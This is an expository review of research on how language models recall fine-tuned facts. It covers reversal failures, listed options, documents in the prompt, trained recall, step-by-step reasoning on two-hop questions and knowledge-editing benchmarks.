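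The list also supplies the missing item, but narrowing the choice is not enough by itself. Berglund and colleagues compared the probabilities of only two names, yet the GPT-3 models did not favour the correct one. Lampinen and colleagues likewise scored the correct name against three wrong ones. In the multiple-choice test, by contrast, the names are in the prompt, so the model can process them before it answers. This comparison is across different models, so it is only suggestive.

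In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on ordinary facts by giving them the first token of the correct answer and letting them continue. On answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in English, while a random token made every model less accurate. Some of the gain must come from information in the token itself. To test whether the models also recognised correct openings, Sok and colleagues compared these with wrong openings that were of the same type and equally probable beforehand. The models continued the correct openings more confidently, but they rarely found them without the answer key because they preferred their own wrong ones. If reversed facts behave similarly, a model may recognise Daphne Barrington's name but still need someone else to supply it.

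Lin and colleagues also argue against the objection that the models just associate words that appeared together. "Daphne Barrington" and "A Journey Through Time" share many training sentences, so a model might match them without understanding the sentences. But Lin and colleagues point out that "Uriah Hawthorne" and "Abyssal Melodies" also appeared together, and listing the options didn't help in that case. They add that the facts the models wrote down suggest the models do more than match words.

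The reply counts against associations that ignore word order, but it does not rule out a one-way association in which a name triggers the description that usually followed it. Their own explanation relies on such an association. The multiple-choice scores therefore do not establish their conclusion that the models understand the two statements as equivalent. The models may well understand this, since they can reverse a statement that is in the prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes reversal failures to the order of the training text rather than to a failure to understand inverse relations, based on controlled experiments with knowledge-graph data.

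Listing options can correct individual answers, but only if the right name is on the list. A user with a shortlist of directors could just as well ask the model about each of them in turn. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a model to propose names and check them itself, which removes the need for a list. The user would also need to know how the training text presented the facts, because listing options helps the model retrieve name-first facts but makes description-first facts harder to retrieve. If a model names Uriah Hawthorne when asked an open question and Xavier Pendleton when given a list, listing options has made its answers less consistent.

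### Newer models

These experiments used GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and models from 2023 and 2024 that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned, but at least one later model also fails on open questions. When Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same celebrities, it failed the reversed questions if it answered without written reasoning, even with 16 attempts at each.

The closest recent test of listed options is in a Wikipedia study by Calderon and colleagues. They called a question "reverse" if the Wikipedia text gave its answer before the item named in the question. On open questions without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the text's order and 74% when it was reversed. Twelve of the 13 models tested did worse on reversed open questions. When the questions listed four options, the gap disappeared, and nine models did better on the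 reversed ones. Thinking cut GPT-5's gap on open questions from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and struggle only to recall it. The multiple-choice scores can't establish this, because a model can check each option in the direction it learned. Some reversed questions may also have been easy to narrow down. One example asks which band a bassist formed with three former members of Friends Again, and lists Friends Again as one of the four options.

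These results fit the finding that options help with reversed questions, but they do not test the more surprising finding that a model can fail to give a fact when shown options, even though it can state that fact without them. Calderon and colleagues did not fine-tune their models or control the order in which the models learned each fact, and Chaudhry and colleagues asked only open questions about the celebrities. A direct replication would fine-tune a current model on description-first facts and then ask for the names with and without a list of options.

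## Facts supplied in the prompt, and models trained to recall before answering

Listing options helps only if someone already knows which names to list. Two other remedies bring the missing fact into the text: pasting the training documents into the prompt, and training the model to write down what it remembers before it answers. Both do more than reword the question, and both can produce correct answers where rewording fails.

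### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same documents in two ways. In one condition, they fine-tuned the model on the documents and then asked it questions with no documents in the prompt. In the other, they put the documents in the prompt of the standard chat version, which had not been trained on them. They usually included the whole set, but for the largest sets they used one document in eight, because the documents overlapped and the model performed worse with very long prompts.

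The models did not write out answers. For each question the researchers had a fixed set of possible completions, which they kept out of the prompt, and they counted the one that the model found most probable as its choice. They report most results only as charts, so this table gives the pattern in words:

| Material | Example of an inference | After fine-tuning | With documents in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
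| The invented celebrities | From a description to the right name | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| 100 comparisons in nonsense words | "Femp are more dangerous than glon", so glon are less dangerous than femp | Worse than with the prompt | Better, but by a smaller margin |
| 69 syllogisms in nonsense words | All glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
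| Semantic structure benchmark | Reversals, syllogisms and facts about held-out categories | Above chance on some reversals | Better on reversals and syllogisms, little better on held-out categories |

The near-zero score on the celebrities is below chance, since each question had four possible names. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce as completions. Some celebrities had appeared in both orders, so their names had often come after a description in training, whereas Daphne Barrington's never had. The score therefore reflects a bias towards those names as well as a failure to connect the film to its director.

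In the syllogism test, the model chose among six statements built from "all", "some" and "no". Fine-tuning may have beaten chance here because word association sometimes gives the valid answer. A model trained on many examples of "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "all X include Z" without drawing any inference. Word association fails with "some". If some students are musicians and some musicians are pensioners, it doesn't follow that any students are pensioners. The documents in the prompt helped much more on this test, perhaps because association gives the wrong answer for most forms of syllogism.

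The semantic structure benchmark is the most realistic of the four. It starts from a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, each with its own properties and others inherited from broader categories. Lampinen and colleagues replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words, then wrote 2,200 documents of 4 to 20 sentences in the style of an encyclopedia. The wrong answers were hard to rule out because each was true of something else in the hierarchy.

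### Where the prompt's advantage shrinks

When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model that had the documents in its prompt became much less accurate, though the logic of the task had not changed. They suggest that a model uses a long prompt less effectively when it is full of unfamiliar words. A company that pastes in pages of internal product codes might have the same problem.

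The held-out categories were hard for every method. The training documents stated only the parent category of each, and the model had to infer everything else. For example, if a document said only that a wug is a kind of bird, the model would have to infer from the other documents that wugs have wings and lay eggs. Putting the documents in the prompt made little difference, so supplying the premises does not guarantee that a model will draw the conclusions.

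Model size also matters. With Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, putting the documents in the prompt worked less well than ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including the benchmark's syllogisms.

Fine-tuning also did better on the benchmark's reversals than the celebrity experiment would suggest. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may be able to complete "eagles are a type of…" without reversing anything, because it has also learned that eagles have wings, which points to the answer. There are no such supporting facts about Daphne Barrington. Real documents probably fall between the two, since most facts about real people and products come with others that hint at them.

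The scoring method leaves some doubt about the results in both conditions, because ranking the right completion above a few wrong ones is easier than generating it. A model could pass this test yet give a different answer when a user asks the question. When Chaudhry and colleagues later required full written answers on a version of the benchmark, fine-tuned models did poorly at first, even with improved training data.

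Lampinen and colleagues also ran a small experiment that tested a new procedure instead of new facts. They invented "derivatoids", rules for rewriting mathematical expressions (for example, b^x becomes x^b). Putting a few worked examples in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning on them. With more examples, fine-tuning improved while the prompted model stayed about the same. So the prompt's advantage may depend on how much training data there is, at least for tasks like this.

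### Using a prompt to improve the training data

If a model can draw the right inferences when it sees the documents, developers can have it write those inferences down and then train on them. Lampinen and colleagues did this with two kinds of prompt. In the local prompt, they gave the model one sentence at a time, with examples of how to restate and reverse it. Given "trillips are taller than zax", the model should write that zax are shorter than trillips. In the global prompt, they gave the model the whole collection and one target document, and asked it for every consequence it could find by combining them.

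Fine-tuning on the enlarged data improved results on all the main tests, and the fine-tuned model often did better than one given the documents in its prompt. Splitting the new documents into single sentences for training also helped. When a document states a fact twice in different words, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns less from the second.

The improvement on the celebrities is not evidence that the model has learned to reverse other statements, because the tested statements are now in the training data. A prompt that reverses "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" produces the statement that the test asks about. Chaudhry and colleagues left augmentation out of their own celebrity experiment for this reason. The method is still a useful way to fix known facts.

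### Retrieving the right document

Pasting in a whole collection is impractical once it becomes large, so a working system has to find the relevant documents for each question. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, studied the ideal case, where the search never fails. Their example is the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", for which they predict four outcomes:

| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence seen only in training |
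|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

To test this, they trained models from scratch on 20,000 made-up relations and the reversals of all but 200 of them. The models could recall the original relations and could reverse a relation when it was in the prompt. But when they had to rely on relations stored in their weights, they almost always failed on the 200 missing reversals, despite having been trained on the other 19,800.

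This fills a gap in the Gemini comparison, which trained one model on the documents and gave them to a different model in the prompt. Here the same model did both, and after training on a fact, it could still reverse that fact when it appeared in the prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues then supplied a relevant document along with several irrelevant ones, both during training and at test time. Accuracy on the missing reversals became very high. Irrelevant documents alone gave no substantial benefit, so the gain did not come merely from longer prompts.

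The models also had to learn how to use a retrieved document. In the main experiment, an eighth of the training sequences contained a relation and its reversal together. Without these, accuracy on the missing reversals was about 12%, even though the system still retrieved the right document. In a similar test with made-up codebooks, accuracy was about 6%. Commercial chat models were trained on many documents that restate a fact in several ways, which may be why they can usually reverse a fact given in the prompt.

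A real search would often find the right document for a reversed question. For example, "A Journey Through Time" appears both in the question about its director and in the sentence that answers it, so a plain text search would be enough. It is harder to find the right documents for questions that combine two facts, because those questions don't name the bridge entity.

### Training a model to recall first

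Chaudhry and colleagues wanted a model that could bring the relevant facts into the text without a search system. They began with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already had trained reasoning, and trained it further in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on new facts, mixed with some of its earlier instruction and reasoning data so that it would keep those skills.
2. They fine-tuned it on worked examples of recall. Another Gemini model wrote these with the right answer in hand, under instructions to write as though it were discovering the answer. Each step could use only facts whose subject was the item then under consideration. The instructions also called for occasional false memories, followed by corrections.
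3. They used reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers.

For their main experiment, they simplified the semantic structure benchmark to 350 categories, described in 7,140 documents. The worked examples came from only 10 questions, and the reinforcement learning used 974. They also prepared a second set of facts of the same size, with different names and some different properties, which they used only in the first stage.

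Models had to list every valid answer to a question, and their score was the F1 of the list. Ordinary fine-tuned models did badly, partly because they had not learned to give complete lists. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore trained the comparison models with reinforcement learning too, but without written reasoning. This made the comparison fairer, since reinforcement learning can improve factual accuracy even in a model that answers immediately. One comparison model had also been trained on extra inferences of the kind described above, and another had the full set of documents in its prompt.

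On syllogisms, models trained to reason before answering did nearly as well as models given the documents in the prompt. They also did well on reversals that could be answered another way. Suppose one document says that mammals include dogs, and a question asks what kind of animal a dog is. If other documents say that dogs are canines and that canines are mammals, the model can reason forward in two steps, from dogs to canines and from canines to mammals.

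The reasoning model did about as well on the second body of facts as on the first. The model trained on extra inferences lost its whole advantage on the second, because nobody had generated inferences for those facts. This is good evidence that the recall skill carries over to new facts, though both bodies had the same hierarchical structure and nearly the same kinds of question. Transfer from a hierarchy of animals to, say, a company's records would be more convincing.

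Models trained to reason before answering still had difficulty with strict reversals, where the only way to reach the answer is to reverse a stated fact. On the first set of facts, they did worse on these reversals than models trained on extra inferences, probably because those inferences included the test statements themselves. On the second set, they did better than models trained on extra inferences, but still far worse than a model with the documents in its prompt.

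Chaudhry and colleagues do not list a model that was fine-tuned without the second and third stages and then prompted to recall and check facts. Their experiment therefore does not measure how much of the improvement a prompt could have achieved.

### A search through remembered names

Chaudhry and colleagues also trained the model on the celebrities, where every reversal is strict. In one question, the model had to name the "record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken". The answer is Dominic Mullins, but in training his name had always come before the description.

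In a successful attempt, the model first generated the name Cassidy Hammond, recalled an architect who had designed a floating city, and moved on. It also rejected Uriah Hawthorne, whom it recalled as the composer of an underwater symphony. After 22 wrong names, it reached Dominic Mullins, recalled that he was the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, and identified him as the match. It considered a few more people, including another free-diver who had reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, before answering "Dominic Mullins".

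Each check goes from a name to a description, which is the order in the training text, so the model never has to produce "Dominic Mullins" from the words about the Kraken. Listing four names may help in the same way, but the model has to come up with those names itself.

The method fails if the right name never comes up. To make this less likely, Chaudhry and colleagues added 120 training examples of outputting a random name from the collection. A model can go through a small closed set of invented people, but it could not go through every film director in its training data. It would need to narrow the search, for example by the film's country or decade.

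Checking can also go wrong. In the same attempt, the model attributed one restaurant chain to two different people before correcting itself, and assigned one mystery series to two authors without noticing. A simple calculation shows how quickly small errors add up. Let r be the probability that the right name comes up, v the probability that the model then accepts it, w the probability that it wrongly accepts any other name, and m the number of wrong names it checks first. If it stops at the first name it accepts, and the checks are independent:

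P(correct) = r × v × (1 − w)^m

With r = 0.8, v = 0.9, w = 0.02 and m = 22, the model would be right only 46% of the time, even with a false-match rate of 2%. These numbers are illustrative, but Chaudhry and colleagues did find that accuracy on a single attempt was low and that allowing several attempts raised the chance of at least one success. Even then, the model did much worse than one given the facts in its prompt.

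The search works around one-way memory without removing it. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models learn to answer reversed questions only when training makes them predict the item that came first in the original statement. For Dominic Mullins, that would mean training the model to produce his name after his description. Practice at producing random names makes his name available for checking but doesn't link it to the Kraken.

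### Bypassing the memory or changing the weights

The results above come from quite different changes to the model or its input. As before, let q be the plain question, y the answer and θ the fine-tuned weights. Let D be the documents and r a piece of written reasoning, and let φ be the weights after further training in how to reason. The probability of the answer is then:

Documents in the prompt: P_θ(y | D, q)

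Trained reasoning: Σ_r P_φ(r | q) × P_φ(y | r, q)

When the documents are in the prompt, the model can read the answer from D. It would do this equally well, or perhaps better, if it had never trained on those facts, and the model in the Gemini 1.5 Flash experiment had not. Putting the documents in the prompt still gives the best results on reversals, and a company can automate it.

Trained reasoning does depend on what the model stored, but it requires new weights φ.

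The remaining possibility is to keep the weights θ and add an instruction c that asks for recall or reasoning:

Requested reasoning: Σ_r P_θ(r | c, q) × P_θ(y | r, c, q)

This case would most clearly count as a repair by prompting. The best recent evidence on it concerns single facts learned in initial training, such as trivia and medical codes.

### Asking for recall and training for it

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Melody Ma and John Hewitt separated the effect of a "think step by step" cue from that of trained reasoning. These are the scores for GPT-OSS-20B on two sets of factual questions, in per cent:

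| Condition | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning suppressed | 45.2 | 24.6 |
| Usual reasoning | 60.1 | 30.7 |
| Usual reasoning, with the cue | 61.2 | 32.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on TriviaQA | 70.0 | 34.9 |
| After reinforcement learning, with the cue | 70.6 | 36.5 |

The cue raised scores by an average of 0.8 points across four models. Suppressing reasoning in the three open models lowered their scores by 6.9 points. Reinforcement learning on TriviaQA raised the model's score by 9.9 points on that dataset and by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, which it had not been trained on. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct reasoning helped less, raising its TriviaQA score to 63.8%.

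The trained model's reasoning was slightly longer but not obviously better. When asked who wrote "Plain Tales from the Hills", the original model raised Rabindranath Tagore as a possibility and then answered "Abdul Hamid". After the training, it simply wrote "Rudyard Kipling". Ma and Hewitt note that text that helps a model recall a fact need not look like a deduction, as long as it leads the model to the fact.

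A more specific prompt did much more for models that had not been trained to reason. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) compared eight pairs of models, each with a standard chat version and a reasoning version. In one test, the models chose the meaning of medical codes from several options. Their structured prompt told the model to work through the relevant part of the coding system before answering. For code 57.95, that means recalling the chapter, then the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure, replacing a urinary catheter.

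DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, answered 54.1% of the medical questions correctly when it had to answer directly. It reached 63.2% with a general request for an explanation and 71.7% with the structured prompt. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% when asked for just the answer. On PopQA, a set of open questions about less well-known people and things, the structured prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 43% to 56.9%, the same as DeepSeek-R1's score with that prompt.

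This is the strongest evidence here that changing the prompt alone can bring out facts already in the weights. This approach probably works best when the facts are organized in a way the prompt can follow. Medical codes are grouped into chapters and subgroups, so someone who knows the system can write a prompt that narrows the search step by step. The invented link between Daphne Barrington and her film has no comparable structure to guide the search.

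Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training in recall carries over to other facts. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on rare facts it had got wrong, then tested it on separate, common facts it had also got wrong. It answered 10.1% of these correctly, against 0.96% after supervised fine-tuning on the same rare facts. The starting score was zero because the test contained only questions the model had failed three times. Some of the improvement might come from luck on a new attempt, but the low score after supervised fine-tuning suggests that luck accounts for very little.

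Most of the gain came from having the model generate new attempts as it improved and training it on the correct ones. It reached 9.6% this way, but only 2.4% when the researchers fine-tuned it once on a fixed collection of its correct attempts. A prompt can tell a model to search its memory, but it can't provide this kind of training.

### Why writing helps with a single fact

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when the question has no steps to work through, such as "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" Gekhman and colleagues tested models whose trained reasoning they could switch on and off. With up to 100 attempts at each question, reasoning consistently raised the chance of at least one correct answer, and in some cases nearly doubled it. They found two causes of this improvement.

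Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered, but very long filler eventually did harm. They note that early studies of step-by-step prompting found no benefit from filler. Models may need training before they can use the extra tokens this way.

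The rest of the benefit comes from recalling related facts. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings and answered correctly. The researchers then took the facts it had recalled, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. The model again answered correctly. Across both sets of questions, such facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length. Related facts in a prompt can therefore help a model recall a fact they do not state.

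Reasoning is much better at recovering stored facts than at compensating for missing ones. Calderon and colleagues looked at facts that models with trained reasoning could not recall directly. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models could complete in their original Wikipedia context, but no more than 20% of the rest.

Recalling false facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the harder of two sets of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, but 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the other set, it was right 71.1% and 32.2% of the time. Difficult questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, and the difference remained. They estimate that choosing only attempts with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9%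 to 31.3% on the harder set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other. Their checker verified facts by web search, which would not work for facts that exist only in a company's fine-tuning data. Anyone who could check those facts against the original documents could put the documents in the prompt instead.

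## Combining two learned facts, with and without written steps

A two-hop question requires combining two stored facts. Models that fail such questions when they answer immediately often succeed when they first write down the bridge entity, which links the two facts. For facts added by fine-tuning, the best evidence of this comes from models that were also trained to write such steps, so it is hard to tell how much the prompt contributes.

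### Early evidence from invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. One was Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996. The models learned to state almost everyone's birth date. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned them on questions that required a simple operation on a stored fact, such as whether Anya was born in an even-numbered month. They tested the models on people whose biographies the models had been trained on, but about whom they had seen no questions of this kind.

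Some models trained only on immediate answers. Others trained on a mixture in which about half the answers stated the relevant fact first ("October") and then gave the result. These are the scores after training on questions about 10,000 people, in per cent:

| Question | Guessing | Trained and tested without steps | Trained on the mixture, tested without steps | Trained on the mixture, tested with steps |
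|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0 | 75.9 | 80.3 | 94.2 |
| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2 | 65.4 | 67.0 | 87.7 |
| Does this person's major rank above that one's? | 50.5 | 52.5 | 54.1 | 88.8 |

Practice with written steps greatly improved the model's accuracy if it could also write steps in the test, but otherwise helped very little. With steps, most of the remaining errors came from recall. On the even-month question, the model wrote the right month for 91% of people. Guessing for the rest would have given a score of 95.5%, close to its actual score. Far more training nearly closed the gap for even months, but not for majors, which Allen-Zhu and Li had ranked in an arbitrary order. Without steps, the models were barely better than chance at comparing majors, even after 2.5 million training examples.

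Given a birth date, a university and an employer, the models almost never named the right person, whatever the training method or prompt. They succeeded only if the biographies had put some of these details before the name.

### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, ran a similar test on much more capable models. They invented 693 triplets of the form "Russ is married to Hay; Hay was born in Showing". The names are odd because each is a single token for Llama 3. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born, and Hay is the bridge entity.

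The training data included both facts from every triplet, in separate documents. For 450 triplets, it also included the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with written steps. The other 243 two-hop questions were kept for testing. With 30 wordings of each pair, the training data contained 68,580 question–answer pairs, about a fifth of them with written steps.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly. With written steps, they did well on the new two-hop questions, although GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini. Without steps, all four scored at chance, even though fine-tuning had included direct answers to 450 questions of the same kind.

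As with reversals, a model could fail to produce the right city and still assign it a slightly higher probability than other cities. Balesni and colleagues checked this in the Llama and Qwen models by comparing the prediction error on the correct city with the error on a random city from the other answers. The two errors were nearly identical throughout training. The models could produce the facts that Russ's spouse was Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, yet "Showing" was no more probable than any other city as the birthplace of Russ's spouse.

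The test also blocked these two models from answering with anything but a city, so their wrong answers contradicted facts they could state.

### Combining facts without steps

The 2024 version of the paper concluded that models completely fail to combine separately learned facts unless they write out the steps. A 2025 revision narrowed this claim. Models can now combine facts without written steps in three known settings.

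Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions without written steps when both facts appeared in the same training document. It may not have combined the facts, since a model can learn to associate Russ with Showing from a document that mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing. When facts about 10 other triplets separated the two facts, accuracy fell to chance, though the prediction error stayed slightly better than random.

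Models can also combine two facts when both are in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, without fine-tuning, the relevant triplet mixed with 10 others in random order. The model answered some of the questions correctly without writing any steps.

The most surprising result involves combining a new fact with one the model learned in its initial training. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favorite language. The model already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 small sets of such facts, it recalled the new fact more than 99% of the time and the old one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps, roughly a third of the rate it would have reached by combining the facts every time it recalled both. It couldn't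 have learned these answers as direct associations, because no training text linked Nadia to Odersky.

Balesni and colleagues leave this result unexplained. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests one possible explanation. Its small models, trained from scratch on symbolic facts, failed on a two-hop question if the second fact had never been the second step of a combined question in training. Hay's birthplace had never been used that way, nor had the second fact in any other test triplet. Text from initial training may well have used the fact about Scala's creator as a second step, though this is conjecture.

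Larger models do better on facts from initial training. In January 2026, Redwood Research tested recent models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without written steps, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, and Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Language models can therefore sometimes combine two facts without written steps. The complete failure occurs only with facts that a model learned separately and through fine-tuning alone.

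### What "step by step" calls up

In the Russ and Hay experiment, the prompt that worked combined the instruction "Answer the following questions step by step" with twenty worked examples from the training data. But the same instruction had accompanied every training answer that contained steps, about 13,500 of them. The model had therefore already practised responding to this instruction by naming the spouse and then giving the spouse's birthplace.

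The routine carried over to 243 triplets that the model had never seen in a two-hop question. This meets the standard of working on new facts, though only for the same two relations, marriage and birthplace. It is less clear whether the prompt caused this result.

In an appendix, Balesni and colleagues report training Llama 3 8B on two reduced versions of the data, one without the step-by-step answers and one without any two-hop questions. Both models learned the single facts about as well as before, but they were significantly worse at two-hop questions when told to work step by step. Without steps, every version stayed at chance. Much of the original success therefore depended on training with written steps.

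Even so, the test probably understates what a prompt can do. Llama 3 8B Instruct could already write out steps before this fine-tuning. With the step-by-step answers removed from the training data, only short answers remained, and training on tens of thousands of them may have taught the model to stop writing steps. A fairer comparison would keep some step-by-step answers on unrelated subjects, which would preserve the general tendency to write steps without training the model to go from a spouse to a birthplace.

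Asking a model to write out its steps works without special training when the model learned the facts during its initial training. Balesni and colleagues gave 19 commercial and open models real two-hop questions, such as who founded the record label of The Centurians, and counted only those for which the model knew both facts. When they had to answer immediately, many of the models scored zero in most question categories. Asking for steps, without any fine-tuning, raised accuracy substantially in every model family. The models' developers had already trained them on a good deal of step-by-step text, but not on these questions.

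### Replacing a fact and asking what follows

Knowledge editing aims to replace a single fact in a trained model without changing the rest. Two benchmarks from 2023 test whether an edit also changes the model's answers about the consequences of that fact. They are useful here because some of their prompts ask for written steps from models that were not trained to write steps about the edited facts.

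*MQuAKE*, by Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), uses questions that depend on a chain of two to four facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Most of the edits are deliberately false. One example changes the creator of WALL-E to James Watt and moves his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing.

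Zhong and colleagues edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by fine-tuning one layer and by three methods, MEND, ROME and MEMIT, that calculate changes to particular weights. They also built a system called MeLLo, which leaves the weights alone. It prompts the model to split a question into smaller ones and answer each. A search program finds the edited fact closest to each small question, and the model revises its answer if the two conflict. These are the results for false edits, in per cent:

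| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chain questions, answered directly | Chain questions, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing (original facts) | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| MeLLo (edits retrieved into the prompt) | – | – | 38.9 |

Asking the edited models for written steps recovered some of the accuracy lost to editing, but not most of it. Retrieving the edits into the prompt restored accuracy to about its level before editing. Written steps may have recovered so little partly because an edited model still holds traces of the old fact and can write "Boris Johnson" as its first step. By contrast, Russ had no earlier spouse to compete with Hay. GPT-J is also a weak model by present standards, and written steps did not help it on these questions even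 before the edits.

A second set of questions used real changes between 2021 and 2023, nearly all about who holds an office. Asking for written steps had a larger effect on these questions. It raised the accuracy of the model edited with MEND from 16.0% to 38.2%, compared with 46.8% for the unedited model on the old facts. This is good evidence that a prompt alone can sometimes recover the consequences of a fact written into the weights.

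MeLLo depends on finding the right edit. When its memory held the edits for 3,000 questions instead of one, accuracy fell from 38.9% to 14.2% with GPT-J and from 52.1% to 30.9% with the stronger GPT-3.5. On the real changes, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 85.5% with all 1,868 in memory.

*MQuAKE* words each chain question in three ways and gives full credit if the model answers any one of them correctly, so its scoring doesn't penalize a model for contradicting itself on the other two.

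Accuracy also depends on whether the edited fact comes first or last in the chain. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, points out that if it comes last, the answer is the word that fine-tuning taught the model to produce. Most of the two-hop questions in the version of *MQuAKE* that Shi used are of this kind, and fine-tuned models got 81–89% of them right. If the edited fact comes first, the model has to use it to recall a second fact. On those questions, three fine-tuned models scored about 30% without written steps, although they recalled 97–100% of the new facts and could combine their original facts about half the time. Shi raised the score to 62–71% by using a training objective that acts on the model's internal representation of the bridge entity, which links the two facts.

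*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces the other benchmark, *RippleEdits*, which covers six kinds of consequence of an edit. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother. The model should then list Prince as the brother's sibling, give the professions of Prince's siblings, and name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). It should also give the same answers about "Prince Roger Nelson", still list the siblings he already had, and still name the same mother.

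Cohen and colleagues compared editing a model's weights with a prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. The models answered in a few words, without written steps. On average, the prompt beat the weight-editing method ROME by 29 points for a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights and by more than 10 points for GPT-NeoX. On questions that combine a recently added fact with another fact, however, the prompt raised LLaMA's accuracy from 47.8% to 74.8% but lowered GPT-NeoX's from 54.3% to 29.0%.

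With the new fact in its prompt, GPT-3 answered all of those questions correctly, but only 33.3% of questions about logical consequences such as the symmetry of siblinghood. In a sample of its replies to the latter, it declined to answer 49% of the time, with phrases like "unknown". LLaMA similarly abstained in 71% of its failures when the new fact was in the prompt, compared with 45% after ROME, and it was less likely to give the old answer or a wrong new one. Putting a fact in the prompt can therefore reduce contradictions even when the model still misses the consequence.

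### Naming the middle entity

A prompt can also name the bridge entity and leave the model to recall both facts. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Atoms, Not Knowledge*, tried this with 50 invented chains, each linking an entity A to B and B to C. In one training run, the model correctly answered 13 of the 50 two-hop questions without this help and 27 when the prompt named B.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the model can use a stored fact but does not look up the intermediate one unprompted. The gain may have a simpler explanation. When they asked about each link separately, the same model recalled 22 of the facts linking A to B and 28 of those linking B to C. Once the prompt names B, the model only has to recall the link from B to C, so a score of 27 is almost exactly what one would expect.

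The 13 is harder to interpret, and the experiment doesn't settle whether this model combines facts. If recall of the two links is independent, the model should know both for about 22 × 28 / 50 ≈ 12 chains. Gao and colleagues take the closeness of 12 and 13 as a sign that the facts do not combine, but a model that combined them every time it knew both would get the same score. However, the model also produced stored answers to 10 of 50 deliberately mismatched questions, so many of the 13 may be accidental.

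Gao and colleagues' setup is also quite different from ordinary fine-tuning. They wrote the facts into a lookup table attached to a model with only 124 million weights, and left the rest of the model unchanged. When they wrote six chains into the table of a commercial-scale Qwen model, naming the bridge entity did not help, because what the model had learned earlier overrode the new facts.

### Why steps help here and not with reversals

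Written steps turn a two-hop question into two questions that the model has already learned to answer. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" makes "Hay" probable after a mention of Russ's spouse, and training on "Hay was born in Showing" makes "Showing" probable after a mention of Hay's birthplace. If the model must get both right, then:

P(correct with steps) ≈ P(Hay | Russ's spouse) × P(Showing | Hay's birthplace)

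If the model recalled each fact 95% of the time, it would be right about 90% of the time. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model struggles without written steps because the bridge entity has two roles. The model learned to produce "Hay" as an answer in one document and to start from "Hay" in another, and the internal state that leads to the answer may not be usable as a starting point. Writing the name down removes the problem because the model can then read "Hay" as ordinary text.

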